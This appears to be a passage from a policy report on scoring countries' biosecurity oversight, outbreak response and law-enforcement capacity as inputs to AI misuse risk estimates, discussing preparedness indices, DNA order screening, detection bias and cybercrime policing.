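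Central banks in rich and emerging economies gave similar answers. A country could therefore have excellent cybersecurity laws and still have no good way for people to buy groceries during an outage. However, the survey covered only 25 central banks and recorded their expectations, not test results. Giesecke+Devrient also sells technology for digital currencies, which the report recommends for offline payments. Better evidence would come from timed exercises in which banks and shops switch to their backup systems and record how many payments still go through.

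## Measuring biosecurity oversight and outbreak response

Biosecurity oversight makes a biological attack harder to prepare. It includes rules for laboratories that keep dangerous pathogens, control of research that others could misuse, and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Outbreak response limits the damage once a disease is spreading. It depends on laboratories that can identify the pathogen, officials who trace and isolate cases, and hospitals that can treat the sick. In the harm formula, oversight mainly affects the share of attacks not stopped, while response affects the size of the loss.

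A country's biosecurity oversight and outbreak response are not always equally strong. A health ministry that has fought several Ebola outbreaks may be very good at tracing contacts in a country where nobody inspects university laboratories. A reviewer therefore needs a separate estimate for each. The available scores cover both, but researchers have mostly tested them by how well they predicted what happened during COVID-19, which is a test of response.

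### Three instruments and who fills them in

The International Health Regulations, a binding agreement among 196 states, require governments to be able to detect and control diseases that could cross borders, and to report on this ability every year. Governments report through a World Health Organization (WHO) questionnaire called the States Parties Self-Assessment Annual Reporting tool (SPAR). Officials rate their own country on a five-level scale for each of 35 indicators, such as laboratory testing and early warning.

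After the Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in 2014, several review panels concluded that self-assessment was not necessarily accurate. In 2016 WHO therefore introduced the Joint External Evaluation (JEE). The country first scores itself, then outside experts visit and agree on scores with local officials, again on five levels. The current edition covers 19 technical areas, and the reports are public. A government has to volunteer and find the money. WHO recommends a new evaluation every four to five years.

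The Global Health Security Index (GHS Index) scores countries from 0 to 100 and needs no cooperation from their governments. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, developed it with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the research company Economist Impact. According to NTI, researchers for the 2021 edition answered 171 questions about each country using only public information. The questions fall into six categories: prevention, detection and reporting, rapid response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and "risk environment". The last covers conditions outside the health service, such as government effectiveness and public trust in medical advice.

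| | Who scores the country | Coverage | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR | Its own government | Nearly all states (184 in 2021) | Every year, compulsory |
| JEE | Visiting experts and local officials together | States that volunteer | About every four to five years |
| GHS Index | Outside researchers, from public sources | 195 countries | Editions in 2019 and 2021 |

These instruments mostly record whether a capacity exists, so they are closer to measures of commitment than of performance. The JEE is a partial exception, because a visiting team can ask officials to show that a system works.

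### Self-assessed and external scores compared

Because SPAR and the JEE share many indicators, researchers can check how far governments overrate themselves. In *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity*, Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues (2026) compared the two for 93 states that had completed both in the same year. They matched equivalent indicators, converted the five levels to a 100-point scale, and subtracted the external score from the government's own. Across 1,445 matched pairs between 2016 and 2023, governments rated themselves 13.2 points higher on average (95 per cent interval 10.3 to 16.0). Each level is worth 20 points, so this is about two thirds of a level.

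The gap fell from 20 points in 2016 and 2017 to 6 points in the 2022 and 2023 editions. In the latest editions, 25 of the 28 matched indicators no longer differed significantly. Clearer definitions and a new scoring scheme probably account for much of the change. However, the last period contains only 22 evaluations, so a real difference can easily fail to reach significance. All the researchers work for WHO, which runs both instruments.

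Over the whole period, governments and outsiders disagreed most about countries in the middle of the scale, between 40 and 80 points, and agreed more about very weak and very strong ones. A reviewer can therefore rely on the scores more to identify countries that clearly lack a capacity than to judge the many countries in between. Early warning and emergency response, which both matter a great deal in an outbreak, were among the indicators with the largest gaps, at more than 20 points. Bishowkarma and colleagues suggest that officials may give credit for having a system, whereas visiting experts assess whether it works. They also caution that the external score is not a gold standard, since it depends on who is on the team.

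There is no good basis for marking down only the scores that poor countries give themselves. Tsai and Turbat (2020), in *Is countries’ transparency associated with gaps between countries’ self and external evaluations*, compared the two kinds of score for 74 countries with early JEE reports. External scores were 1 to 1.5 levels lower than self-assessed ones. More developed countries were more likely to have a large gap (odds ratio 3.18, interval 1.71 to 5.93), and civil liberties made no significant difference after adjusting for development. Bishowkarma and colleagues found similar gaps in the richest and poorest groups, 11.0 and 11.5 points, and the largest gap, 16.9 points, in lower-middle-income countries.

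Tsai and Turbat also noticed that most governments lowered their own scores between 2016 and 2017, when external evaluations were becoming common. The prospect of a visit may have made officials more careful, although falling budgets could also have lowered the scores.

The two instruments agree somewhat more on how countries rank than on the scores they receive. *An ecological study on the association between International Health Regulations* found correlations of 0.51 to 0.79 between matched items. A self-assessment can therefore help to rank countries roughly, but a reviewer who needs to know whether a country meets a minimum standard should prefer the external score.

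### How countries score on oversight

Countries do much worse on oversight than on health security in general. The average overall score in the 2021 GHS Index was 38.9 out of 100, according to Devex's *World dangerously unprepared for future pandemics, 2021 GHS Index finds* (2021). The index's own data page, GHS Index's *Global preparedness*, gives these world averages for parts of the prevention category:

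- immunisation: 63.3
- biosafety, which protects people from laboratory accidents: 20.9
- biosecurity, which protects pathogens from theft and misuse: 18.7
- oversight of dual-use research, meaning legitimate research that someone could also use to do harm: 2.6

The world average for dual-use research is 2.6, so nearly every country must score close to zero. The indicator therefore hardly helps a reviewer compare countries, though it shows that this kind of oversight is rare everywhere, at least in public documents. Some governments may lose points because they keep laboratory security details confidential. But JEE teams can see more than the public can, and *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* reports that both instruments showed inadequate biosecurity capacity and policies in the vast majority of countries.

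More recent data exist for Africa. In July 2026 the Brown University Pandemic Center, now a partner in the GHS Index, announced a separate index for the continent. The center's *Africa’s Health Security Capacity Has Improved, but No Country is Adequately Prepared* (2026) reports better capacity overall but calls biosecurity and biosafety "critically low". The data were collected between June 2025 and January 2026 and, according to the GHS Index website, may not fully reflect recent cuts in American and European aid.

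Global BioLabs (2023), a project that tracks laboratories working with the most dangerous pathogens, describes a worldwide boom in building such laboratories and is particularly concerned about those in countries with weak oversight. About three quarters of the operating laboratories at the highest safety level are in cities. A new laboratory may improve a country's outbreak response by identifying pathogens faster, but it also needs inspection, and the country may have no inspectors.

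A country can score highly even if its laws don't cover newer methods. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a legal review published in April 2026, looked at countries that the GHS Index rates highly for their biosecurity laws. Only a few have updated these laws to cover synthetic DNA and RNA as well as natural pathogens. France has done so but has not told suppliers how to screen orders. Singapore's export law covers synthetic material, but its law on domestic use and transfer lists only natural pathogens.

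### Screening DNA orders

Researchers routinely order custom DNA from commercial suppliers. A supplier that screens its orders compares the requested sequence with a database of dangerous ones and checks whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. If something looks wrong, staff investigate before shipping the order. This makes screening one of the few points where someone other than the customer can stop a dangerous project before laboratory work begins.

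Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only 69 of more than 700 known DNA suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. The count comes from IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva where one of the researchers works. It does not establish what share of DNA ships unchecked, because suppliers differ greatly in size and some may screen without saying so. It also does not measure how many dangerous orders the screening systems catch.

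Screening rules are patchy even in rich countries. When Zakaria and colleagues wrote, the United States had ordered its agencies to develop a screening strategy, and Congress was considering a legal duty to screen. The European Union and New Zealand had proposed binding rules, and the United Kingdom had published detailed voluntary guidance for suppliers. In interviews across 15 African countries, researchers told IBBIS that their suppliers did little or no screening, usually because the government had no policy on it rather than because anyone objected to one.

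Screening of DNA orders is hard to score by country because the supplier and the customer may be in different countries. Even if a government requires every domestic supplier to screen, people in that country can still order from abroad. Good screening by a country's suppliers also protects people in other countries. Suppliers that skip the checks can sell faster and more cheaply, so firms in a strict country may lose business to them. A reviewer should therefore record both how well each country's own suppliers screen and whether its rules apply to imported DNA.

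*India's DNA synthesis landscape*, published in October 2026, proposes that India track the proportion of its suppliers that check both sequences and customers, and whether suppliers use a channel for reporting worrying orders. These indicators would show much more about current practice than the existence of a guideline does.

### Novices in the laboratory with AI help

How much oversight matters depends partly on how many people could prepare an attack without expert training. Tests of a model's written answers measure this poorly, because laboratory work also takes manual skill. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience tasks that together resembled the work needed to produce a virus. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet.

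About 5 per cent of the AI group and 7 per cent of the internet group completed the core sequence of tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In a later analysis of the pooled results, AI raised success on a typical task by an estimated factor of 1.4, but the interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be a moderate decrease or a large increase.

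The trial took place in the summer of 2025 and used the models available then. Developers have since released much stronger models, and the trial cannot show what a novice could achieve with those. It also did not include trained biologists, who might gain more from the same advice. It is still the most direct evidence on the question because it measured what people did in the laboratory. The trial would have supported a low figure for the model's contribution in the harm formula for a release in mid-2025, but the reviewer would need a new trial for a release today.

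### Early tests against COVID-19

The first GHS Index appeared in October 2019, around the time the virus behind COVID-19 began to circulate. It ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second, and both later recorded very large numbers of COVID-19 deaths. Researchers soon began to examine whether the scores had any predictive validity.

Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, looked at how soon countries found their first COVID-19 case and how many people had died by 1 July 2020. By 20 February, 26 countries outside China had reported cases. Those with higher GHS scores tended to find theirs slightly sooner (r = −0.32, where −1 would be a perfect relationship and 0 none). But air travel from the affected Chinese cities predicted the timing much better (r = −0.61), and once the researchers accounted for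 it, the index added almost nothing to the prediction.

Countries with higher scores had more deaths per million people (r = 0.31 for the GHS Index and 0.37 for the JEE), the opposite of what the scores should predict. Neither score was a significant predictor of deaths in a model that included the share of people aged 65 and over. The paper's full title says the scores "are not correlated" with either outcome, which is a little too strong because there were weak correlations, although travel and age could account for most of them.

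This test was difficult for any score to pass because nobody knew when the virus had arrived in each country. The date of the first reported case depends on when the virus arrived as well as how quickly it was detected. Countries that missed all their early cases were not among the 26.

The correlation between countries' scores and their death rates also changed over time. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the United Kingdom and the larger members of the European Union, 20 countries in all. These countries are close together, have populations of similar age and keep fairly reliable records. In July 2020, those with higher scores had higher death rates (r = 0.52). At the end of that year there was no correlation. By July 2021, countries with higher scores had lower death rates (r = −0.55), and by the end of 2021 this correlation was stronger (r = −0.71).

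The scores had not changed, but the virus had reached more places. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia were among the five countries with the lowest death rates in July 2020, but a year later they were among the five with the highest. In an early comparison, countries that the virus reached late had looked well defended. Goldschmidt says the early studies judged too soon, which seems fair, although his sample is small and he does not claim that the result applies elsewhere. He also found that income per head was about as closely related to excess deaths as the index was (r = −0.71 against −0.69).

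Findings in the wider literature seem to conflict. Prasiska, Osei and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Health Security Index and Its Role*, reviewed 20 studies, of which 12 examined deaths. Seven found more deaths in countries with higher scores, three found fewer and three found no significant relationship. (One study counts twice because its result changed over time.) The studies that relied on officially recorded deaths share a fault, and a tally like this is misleading if many of its studies have the same one.

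### Detection bias

A country records a COVID-19 death only if somebody tests the patient, or at least recognises the disease, and reports it. Countries with strong health institutions do this more often. Detection bias is the error that results when an analyst treats the recorded harm as the actual harm:

**recorded deaths = actual deaths × share recorded**

In a hypothetical example, two countries have equal populations. The first has strong institutions and loses 8,000 people, of whom it records 75 per cent, or 6,000. The second has weak institutions and loses 20,000, of whom it records 9 per cent, or 1,800. The official statistics show more than three times as many deaths in the better-prepared country, although the other country actually lost two and a half times as many people.

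The two shares are close to real regional averages. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) compares each country's reported COVID-19 deaths up to the end of 2021 with the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation's estimate of the full total. Rich countries had reported 74.6 per cent of their estimated deaths and sub-Saharan Africa 8.8 per cent. For infections, the figures were 28.2 and 0.45 per cent.

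The researchers then examined how these shares varied with the GHS Index, after allowing for income. A 10 per cent higher score, such as 55 points rather than 50, was associated with a 10.6 per cent increase in the share of deaths recorded (interval 5.9 to 15.4).

Next they compared death rates in three ways: as reported, as estimated by IHME, and as estimated with a further adjustment for age. A ratio of 1.09 in the table below means that each 10 per cent increase in the index was associated with 9 per cent more deaths. The brackets contain the 95 per cent intervals. If an interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no relationship.

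| | 100 days after the first case or death | 300 days after |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 1.03 (0.93–1.14) | 1.09 (0.98–1.22) |
| Estimated total deaths | 0.93 (0.83–1.04) | 0.99 (0.89–1.10) |
| Estimated total deaths, adjusted for age | 0.84 (0.75–0.95) | 0.90 (0.81–1.00) |

(The article's prose gives 1.03 and 0.93 as the results for day 300, but its own results table has them under day 100.)

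At 300 days, better preparation seems to go with more reported deaths. Correcting for unreported deaths removes this apparent link. The change is the size the formula implies, since the ratio of 0.99 for actual deaths multiplied by 1.11 for the share recorded gives 1.10, almost exactly the ratio for reported deaths. Adjusting for age matters just as much, because countries with high scores tend to have older populations and COVID-19 was far more dangerous for older people. After both corrections, a 10 per cent higher score went with about 10 per cent fewer deaths, though the interval just reaches 1.

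To use this result in a risk estimate, a reviewer would have to extend it to larger differences in score. A score of 60 is a little over seven 10 per cent steps above a score of 30. If the relationship held across that range, the higher-scoring country's death rate would be about 54 per cent lower. But the interval for that figure runs from 78 per cent lower to no difference, so the estimate is far too imprecise to enter as a single number.

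The correction is also less certain than it appears in the table. The totals come from a model, which may fill gaps in the records using national characteristics that also affect the index. When Ledesma and colleagues measured completeness by testing rates, which requires no model, they found no association with the overall index. When they compared excess deaths with reported ones, they found the expected association using IHME's estimates, but not using those from WHO or *The Economist*. Some of the researchers work at NTI and Brown, which produce the index. The regional differences leave little doubt that countries with strong institutions record more of their deaths, but it is still unclear how much of this the index captures beyond a country's wealth.

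Statistics on AI misuse will have the same problem. A country with a skilled incident response team and a good fraud hotline will report more attacks than a country with neither. A developer that used reported incidents to find where its model was doing harm would probably identify some of the best-defended countries.

### Excess deaths from 2020 to 2024

Excess mortality largely avoids the problem of undiagnosed cases. Analysts use deaths in earlier years to predict how many people would have died without the pandemic, then subtract this number from the actual total. The difference includes deaths from the disease even if no doctor diagnosed it, as long as the authorities registered the deaths.

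*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used this measure for 59 countries. Across all 59, countries with higher GHS scores had significantly lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the relationship was weak from 2022 to 2024. When the researchers separated advanced economies from emerging ones, they found no significant relationship within either group in most years.

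So most of the overall pattern came from the difference between richer and poorer countries. Advanced economies scored 57.9 on average, while emerging economies scored 47.4 and had more excess deaths. Jang and colleagues conclude that the index indicates a country's general institutional and economic strength better than it predicts deaths among similar countries. That would make it a poor tool for a reviewer choosing between, say, Portugal and Denmark.

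Preparation may still help despite this result. Splitting 59 countries into two groups leaves few in each, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Wealth may also save lives partly by paying for laboratories and trained staff, and comparing only countries of similar wealth hides some of that benefit. Only countries with complete monthly death records qualified, so the sample is mostly richer countries. It largely omits the places with the weakest institutions, which a reviewer would most like to know about.

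Two parts of the index, early detection and the risk environment, were significantly associated with lower excess mortality in 2021. The association was larger for the risk environment, even though that category has the least to do with medicine. An effective government that people trust may matter more in an epidemic than the number of hospital beds, but the six categories overlap and the researchers advise against treating their effects as independent.

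Detection bias can affect even measures based on excess deaths. After subtracting officially reported COVID-19 deaths, Jang and colleagues found that deaths in the median emerging economy were still about 10 per cent above normal in 2020 and 2021, while advanced economies were close to normal. They attribute this mainly to disrupted health care, but unrecorded COVID-19 deaths would look the same in the data, so disruption may explain only part of it.

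### Whether COVID-19 deaths were the right test

People who build and use these scores often reply that critics misunderstand their purpose. Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023) argue in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?* that SPAR exists to hold governments to their legal obligations and the JEE to find gaps that donors can help to fill. The capacities these assessments list are "necessary, but not sufficient" for a good response. A country also needs leaders who use them and a population that trusts those leaders. Governments cannot sensibly demand good leadership from one another in a questionnaire, so the scores leave most of it out.

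Stoto and colleagues add that a single death total cannot measure a country's success in a pandemic. A country may do well before vaccines arrive and badly afterwards, or protect the rich but not the poor, and it may also care about keeping schools open. They think researchers can learn more about something this complicated from detailed studies of how a response worked or failed than from correlations. NTI (2021) made a similar distinction when it revised the index, saying that the index is meant to measure national capacities but that the pandemic had also shown the importance of political decisions.

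This is a good defence of the scores as lists of things to improve, but it is less help to someone deciding whether to release an AI model, who needs a prediction. A reviewer who uses a preparedness score to estimate how much of the harm a country would avoid is using it for a purpose that its defenders say it does not have. The claim that a capacity is necessary can also be tested only by comparing it with outcomes. It would be wrong if, for example, countries without a certain laboratory system regularly did as well as countries with one.

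COVID-19 may have been an unusually hard case. *Analyzing self-evaluation capacity scores related to infectious disease control* cites a study of outbreaks that crossed borders between 2010 and 2016, in which countries with scores 10 per cent higher had 14 to 20 per cent fewer such outbreaks. Better-prepared countries also notice more outbreaks, which would tend to hide this relationship, so the finding is more credible. Wealth could still explain part of it. The scores may predict how well a country contains ordinary outbreaks better than how it copes with a pandemic that overwhelms nearly every country.

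### An engineered outbreak

A country's performance against COVID-19 could be a poor guide to how it would handle an engineered outbreak. Such an outbreak might begin in several countries at once, leaving none with the weeks of warning that much of eastern Europe had in early 2020. Existing tests and vaccines might not work. Health officials would also have to cooperate with police and intelligence services, and many have never practised doing so.

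The GHS Index separately measures the capacities most relevant to catastrophic events of this kind, including biosecurity, emergency operations, links between health and security authorities, and the distribution of medicines. According to the GHS Index's *Bigger than COVID-19*, 75 per cent of countries scored low on them in 2019, and the world average in 2021 was 29.6. No event has tested this measure's predictive value either.

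The COVID-19 studies offer some help in choosing what to examine. Jang and colleagues found early detection important. Ledesma and colleagues found that, of the scores they reported for day 300, the detection part of the JEE had the strongest relationship with deaths, at 0.73 per 10 per cent step after both corrections (interval 0.63 to 0.86). The relationship for the detection part of the GHS Index was weaker, at 0.96. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because countries differ more on some scores than on others, but they give a reviewer a reason to read the JEE report on surveillance and laboratories before looking up a country's overall rank. Early detection would be even more valuable with an unfamiliar pathogen, because the rest of the response cannot begin until the pathogen is detected.

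COVID-19 showed what countries did once a virus was spreading, but this is not evidence about oversight because it does not show whether their inspectors could have stopped someone from preparing an attack. The absence of past biological attacks is also weak evidence, since a country may have excellent oversight or nobody there may ever have tried.

Laboratory accidents and missing samples are more common than attacks, but counting reports of them is a misleading substitute for counting attacks, because badly run laboratories may not notice accidents that well-run ones would report. A reviewer who counted reports would again find the most trouble where oversight was strongest. Avoiding this requires counting what inspectors and suppliers miss as well as what they report, which is possible only in a test where the organisers know the right answer in advance.

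## Measuring law enforcement against misuse

Police and courts mostly act after a crime has happened. In the harm formula, recovering stolen money raises the share of loss repaired, while arresting offenders and seizing their servers reduces later attempts, which are often against people in other countries. Both require investigators to complete several steps, and failing at any one of them usually ends the case.

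### From a report to a conviction

In this invented example, a man uses an AI model to write convincing messages to a phone company's customers in another country. One woman replies with enough personal details for him to impersonate her. Using a cloned voice, he persuades the company's call centre to move her number to a SIM card that he holds. Anthony, Sambuli and Sharma (2024), in *Security and Trust in Africa's Digital Financial Inclusion Landscape*, list this trick, a SIM swap, among the most persistent threats to people who use digital finance in Africa. The woman's calls and texts now go to his phone, including the codes that protect her mobile-money account, and he empties it. The authorities then have six tasks:

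1. *Receive the report.* The victim has to notice the theft and find an officer who will record it.
2. *Preserve the evidence.* The phone company has to keep its record of the swap and the recording of the call before it routinely deletes them.
3. *Obtain data from abroad.* The messaging service may keep its logs in a third country and release them only after a formal request.
4. *Identify the offender.* Investigators compare the logs with bank records to find the person behind the false names.
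5. *Prosecute.* A prosecutor has to bring charges, and a court has to accept the digital evidence.
6. *Recover the money.* A bank has to freeze the receiving accounts, ideally within hours and long before anyone knows who the thief is.

The third task is harder if the man ran an open-weight model on his own computer, because no developer then has his account details or a record of his requests.

INTERPOL, through which the police forces of 196 countries cooperate, describes similar obstacles in Africa in its *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026). It reports that phone companies often refuse to hand over records of SIM swaps without a court order, which can take weeks. Banks can spot a suspicious transfer but may need a court order to freeze the account, which can take months.

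Suppose that 1,000 such frauds take place, with these illustrative pass rates:

| Step | Share that passes | Cases left |
|---|---|---|
| The victim reports the fraud | 50% | 500 |
| Police preserve the evidence in time | 60% | 300 |
| The data arrive from abroad | 50% | 150 |
| Police identify the offender | 60% | 90 |
| A prosecutor brings charges | 60% | 54 |
| The court convicts | 80% | 43 |

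Only about 4 per cent of the frauds end in a conviction, even though none of the six rates is below half. The rates average 60 per cent, so an index that averaged them would give this country a respectable score. Improving the courts alone would not help much, since convicting every defendant would produce only 54 convictions. If three quarters of victims reported the fraud instead of half, there would be 65.

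One offender may be responsible for hundreds of frauds, so a low figure does not always mean that police achieve little. Grouping cases is also the only practical way to deal with very small thefts. INTERPOL reports that criminals in Kenya obtained more than 123,000 fraudulent SIM cards in 2025 and took an estimated $3.8 million from mobile wallets. That is about $31 per card, far too little to justify an international investigation of each theft. AI models that make small frauds cheaper to commit will worsen this problem.

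Even successful police operations recover only a small share of the money lost. In late 2025, police in 19 African countries arrested 574 people and recovered about $3 million from networks that INTERPOL links to more than $21 million in losses. A later operation in 16 countries recovered $4.3 million against losses of $45 million.

### The Global Organized Crime Index

The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC), a civil-society organisation in Geneva, scores countries on organised crime and on their resilience to it. Its latest index, the *Global Organized Crime Index 2025* (GI-TOC, 2025), covers all 193 UN member states. The scores come from an "expert-led assessment" (GI-TOC, *Gap between criminality and resilience is widening*, 2025) and reflect developments up to the end of 2024 (GI-TOC, *The 2025 Organized Crime Index*, 2025).

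Resilience is the average of 12 indicators, each on a scale from 1 to 10. These world averages are the most relevant to fraud and computer crime:

- international cooperation: 5.90
- law enforcement: 4.84
- judicial system and detention: 4.42
- victim and witness support: 4.25

The score for courts and prisons fell by 0.12 points between 2023 and 2025, the largest fall of any indicator. Scores change slowly, and no country raised its overall average by more than 0.58. The index is therefore of little use to a reviewer judging whether a new cybercrime unit has improved matters since last year.

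The index's main weakness for judging AI misuse is that it measures resilience to organised crime as a whole. A police force that intercepts cocaine well but traces online fraud poorly gets a single score for law enforcement. The indicator considers whether the police have enough resources and specialised units, but this does not establish how many cases they solve, just as a cyber agency can exist formally and do little in practice.

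Across countries, higher overall resilience is only weakly associated with less financial crime, which includes online scams (r = −0.24). More resilient countries tend to have more cyber-dependent crime, such as ransomware (r = 0.32). Denmark, for example, scores 8.21 for resilience and a fairly high 6.50 for cyber-dependent crime. Europe is the most resilient continent and also has the most cyber-dependent crime, according to GI-TOC's *Global Organized Crime Index Continental Overview Europe* (2026).

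GI-TOC concludes that current responses have only a marginal effect on these crimes. That may be true, but simple correlations cannot establish it. Denmark's high exposure may hide the effect of good policing, and experts in rich, digital countries may know more about the attacks. Even so, the correlations give a reviewer no reason to expect less AI misuse where resilience is high.

### INTERPOL's surveys of police capacity

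INTERPOL asks police forces directly what they lack. For the 2026 African assessment it surveyed 49 countries, of which 36 replied. The answers concern several of the steps in the SIM-swap case:

- 94 per cent reported insufficient tools for digital forensics, the recovery and analysis of evidence from devices.
- 17 per cent had a cybercrime unit with more than 100 staff, and many units had fewer than ten.
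- 72 per cent reported slow exchange of data between agencies.
- 89 per cent called cross-border cooperation the greatest barrier to successful investigations.

These answers describe daily police work much more closely than a general resilience score does. But INTERPOL publishes them only as totals for the continent or its regions, so a reviewer cannot use them to compare Ghana with Zambia. Coverage is also uneven, with 94 per cent of countries replying in West Africa but only 56 per cent in East Africa. If the weakest forces were the least likely to answer, the true situation is worse than the totals show. INTERPOL's assessment for its Asia and South Pacific region draws on only 18 countries.

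The report also relies on police describing their own needs. The British government, a donor, paid for it, and it recommends more spending on the police. Health ministries tended to overrate themselves in the WHO questionnaires, but police forces that hope for equipment have a reason to underrate themselves. INTERPOL (2025) reported that, in the previous edition, 90 per cent of African countries said their law enforcement or prosecution capacity needed significant improvement. These countries probably have both a real need and an incentive to report it.

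INTERPOL (2026) announced in August that AI was enabling 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes in Africa, but that figure appears to be a share of countries, not of crimes. The assessment itself breaks it down into 47 per cent "occasionally" and 8 per cent "frequently", two of the answers countries could choose when INTERPOL asked how often they saw AI in their cases. The figure is therefore much less informative than it seems, because a country whose police had noticed AI in a handful of cases would count towards it.

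### The World Cybercrime Index

To estimate how many attempts a country's offenders make, a reviewer needs to know where offenders live. Technical data are a poor guide, because a criminal in Romania can send messages from hijacked computers in the United States. Bruce, Lusthaus and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the global geography of cybercrime with the World Cybercrime Index*, therefore asked 92 professionals who investigate cybercriminals. For each of five types of crime, such as scams or extortion, the experts named up to five countries as the most significant sources. They then rated the offenders there from 1 to 10 on impact, professionalism and technical skill. For each type of crime, a country's score is

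**average rating × share of experts who named the country × 10**

If half the experts named a country and gave it an average rating of 8, it would score 40 out of 100. The overall index combines the five types in a similar way. Russia comes first with 58.4, followed by Ukraine (36.4), China (27.9), the United States (25.0) and Nigeria (21.3). Countries also specialise. Nigeria, for example, scores 52.2 for scams but only 7.9 for technical products and services, such as writing malware.

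The index measures offenders, not the police. The United States and the United Kingdom are both in the top eight, although neither is short of trained investigators. Bruce and colleagues note that corrupt officials may protect criminals in some highly ranked countries, in which case better equipment for the police would not help. The index is more useful for deciding where better policing would protect the most people abroad.

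The answers date from 2021, before criminals had access to today's AI models. Only eight of the experts came from Africa and three from South America, so the survey may have missed offenders there. The experts named 97 countries at least once. The rest score zero, which means only that no expert put them among the five worst for any type of crime.

### Why recorded crime and conviction rates mislead

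Crime statistics may be a simpler score, but they suffer from detection bias, as reported COVID-19 deaths did. INTERPOL suspects that Central Africa's low ransomware figures reflect under-reporting. It puts reported losses from cybercrime in Africa at $484 million in 2025 and the actual direct damage at no less than $5 billion, so reported losses cover at most about a tenth of the total.

Better institutions can also make recorded crime rise. In February 2025 Burkina Faso opened an online platform for reporting cybercrime. If it works, the number of reports will increase even if the number of crimes does not. Some African countries do not treat the creation of deepfakes as a cybercrime, and a country that changes its law will start to record acts it did not count before. An increase in police investigations can also be mistaken for an increase in crime. INTERPOL writes that SIM-swap fraud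 in Kenya rose by 327 per cent, but the headline of the news report it cites refers to a rise in *investigations*.

Prosecution counts have a related fault. Bruce and colleagues point out that these counts may reflect how seriously a country takes cybercrime, or how much it can afford to spend fighting it, rather than how much cybercrime there is. Conviction rates are also flawed, because a country can raise its rate by prosecuting only easy cases. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 frauds. One prosecutes 100 and wins 70, while the other prosecutes only the ten easiest and wins them all. The second country's conviction rate is 100%, compared with 70% for the first, but it secures only one seventh as many convictions.

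A better measure would divide convictions by an estimate of all frauds, which a government can get by asking a random sample of residents whether they were victims. Police would also have to track each case. INTERPOL recommends that they count the cases they resolve, the assets they recover and the evidence that courts accept.

There is very little evidence that any of these measures predicts less AI misuse. The correlations in the Global Organized Crime Index do not support such a prediction, INTERPOL's surveys contain no data on later outcomes, and the World Cybercrime Index does not measure police capacity. Law-enforcement scores need the same kind of test as the Global Cybersecurity Index, with victims' later losses to AI-assisted crime as the outcome. Until someone runs that test, a reviewer can use the measures to find missing capacities but not to calculate how much misuse a police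 force would prevent.

### Cross-border cooperation and the UN convention

The police in the SIM-swap case could do everything right and still fail because another country ignored their request. Cooperation therefore depends partly on which two countries are involved. If one neighbour answers 90 per cent of a force's requests and another answers 10 per cent, the force's chance of success depends on which neighbour the fraudsters operate from.

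The Global Organized Crime Index measures little of this. International cooperation is its highest-scoring indicator, yet most of the African police forces in INTERPOL's survey consider it their greatest difficulty. One reason may be that none of the treaties GI-TOC takes into account is specifically about cybercrime. They cover drugs, corruption, organised crime, the arms trade and endangered species.

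The main new treaty is the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. Its members must criminalize acts such as illegal access to computers, preserve electronic evidence when another member asks, and keep a contact point available 24 hours a day. They can also request evidence about any serious crime, which the treaty defines as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison.

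Governments began signing the convention in Hanoi in October 2025 and can sign until the end of 2026. By the time INTERPOL drafted its 2026 assessment, 21 African states had signed. The convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth state ratifies it, and only between states that have ratified, so a signature alone does not oblige a state to answer requests. The United States, where many companies that hold relevant data are based, did not sign in Hanoi.

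For now, police rely mostly on older arrangements. The best known is the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001, which 13 African states have ratified. INTERPOL finds that even these states apply the convention's rules on round-the-clock assistance inconsistently. A reviewer should therefore treat treaty membership as a measure of commitment, and look for the median time a country takes to answer an urgent request.

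### Police powers and dissidents

INTERPOL counts a shortage of IMSI catchers among the gaps in African police capacity. An IMSI catcher imitates a mobile-phone mast so that nearby phones connect to it and reveal their identity. Police can use one to find someone using a stolen phone number or to list everyone at a demonstration. A country could therefore improve its measured capacity by buying equipment that makes its government's critics less safe.

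Cybercrime laws carry the same risk. In 2025 Kenyan prosecutors used one to charge a software developer who built a website that helped people email parliament their objections to a finance bill. A court dismissed the case. Later that year Kenya amended the same law, and INTERPOL lists the amendment as progress because it targets SIM swaps and scam calls. The High Court soon suspended part of the amendment while considering whether the new rules violated free speech.

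Supporters of stronger powers reply that safeguards can prevent such abuse. A law can define offences narrowly and require an independent judge to approve surveillance. The UN convention forbids members to interpret it as permitting the suppression of human rights, and a state can refuse to help if it believes the aim is to punish someone for their political opinions. Human-rights groups object that the convention leaves much of the detail to national law. They also note that its definition of serious crime depends on the length of the sentence, so a government that punishes criticism with five years in prison can ask other members for evidence against its critics. The right to refuse protects those critics only if officials in the other country recognise that the request is politically motivated.

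The Global Organized Crime Index gives some support for considering courts as well as police. GI-TOC compared changes in criminals' influence within the state between countries whose resilience scores changed and countries whose scores did not. Better scores for courts, victim support and government transparency were associated with less criminal influence, but better scores for law enforcement had no significant effect. Both the resilience scores and the estimates of criminal influence come from the same expert assessment, so the experts' general impression of a country may explain part of this result.

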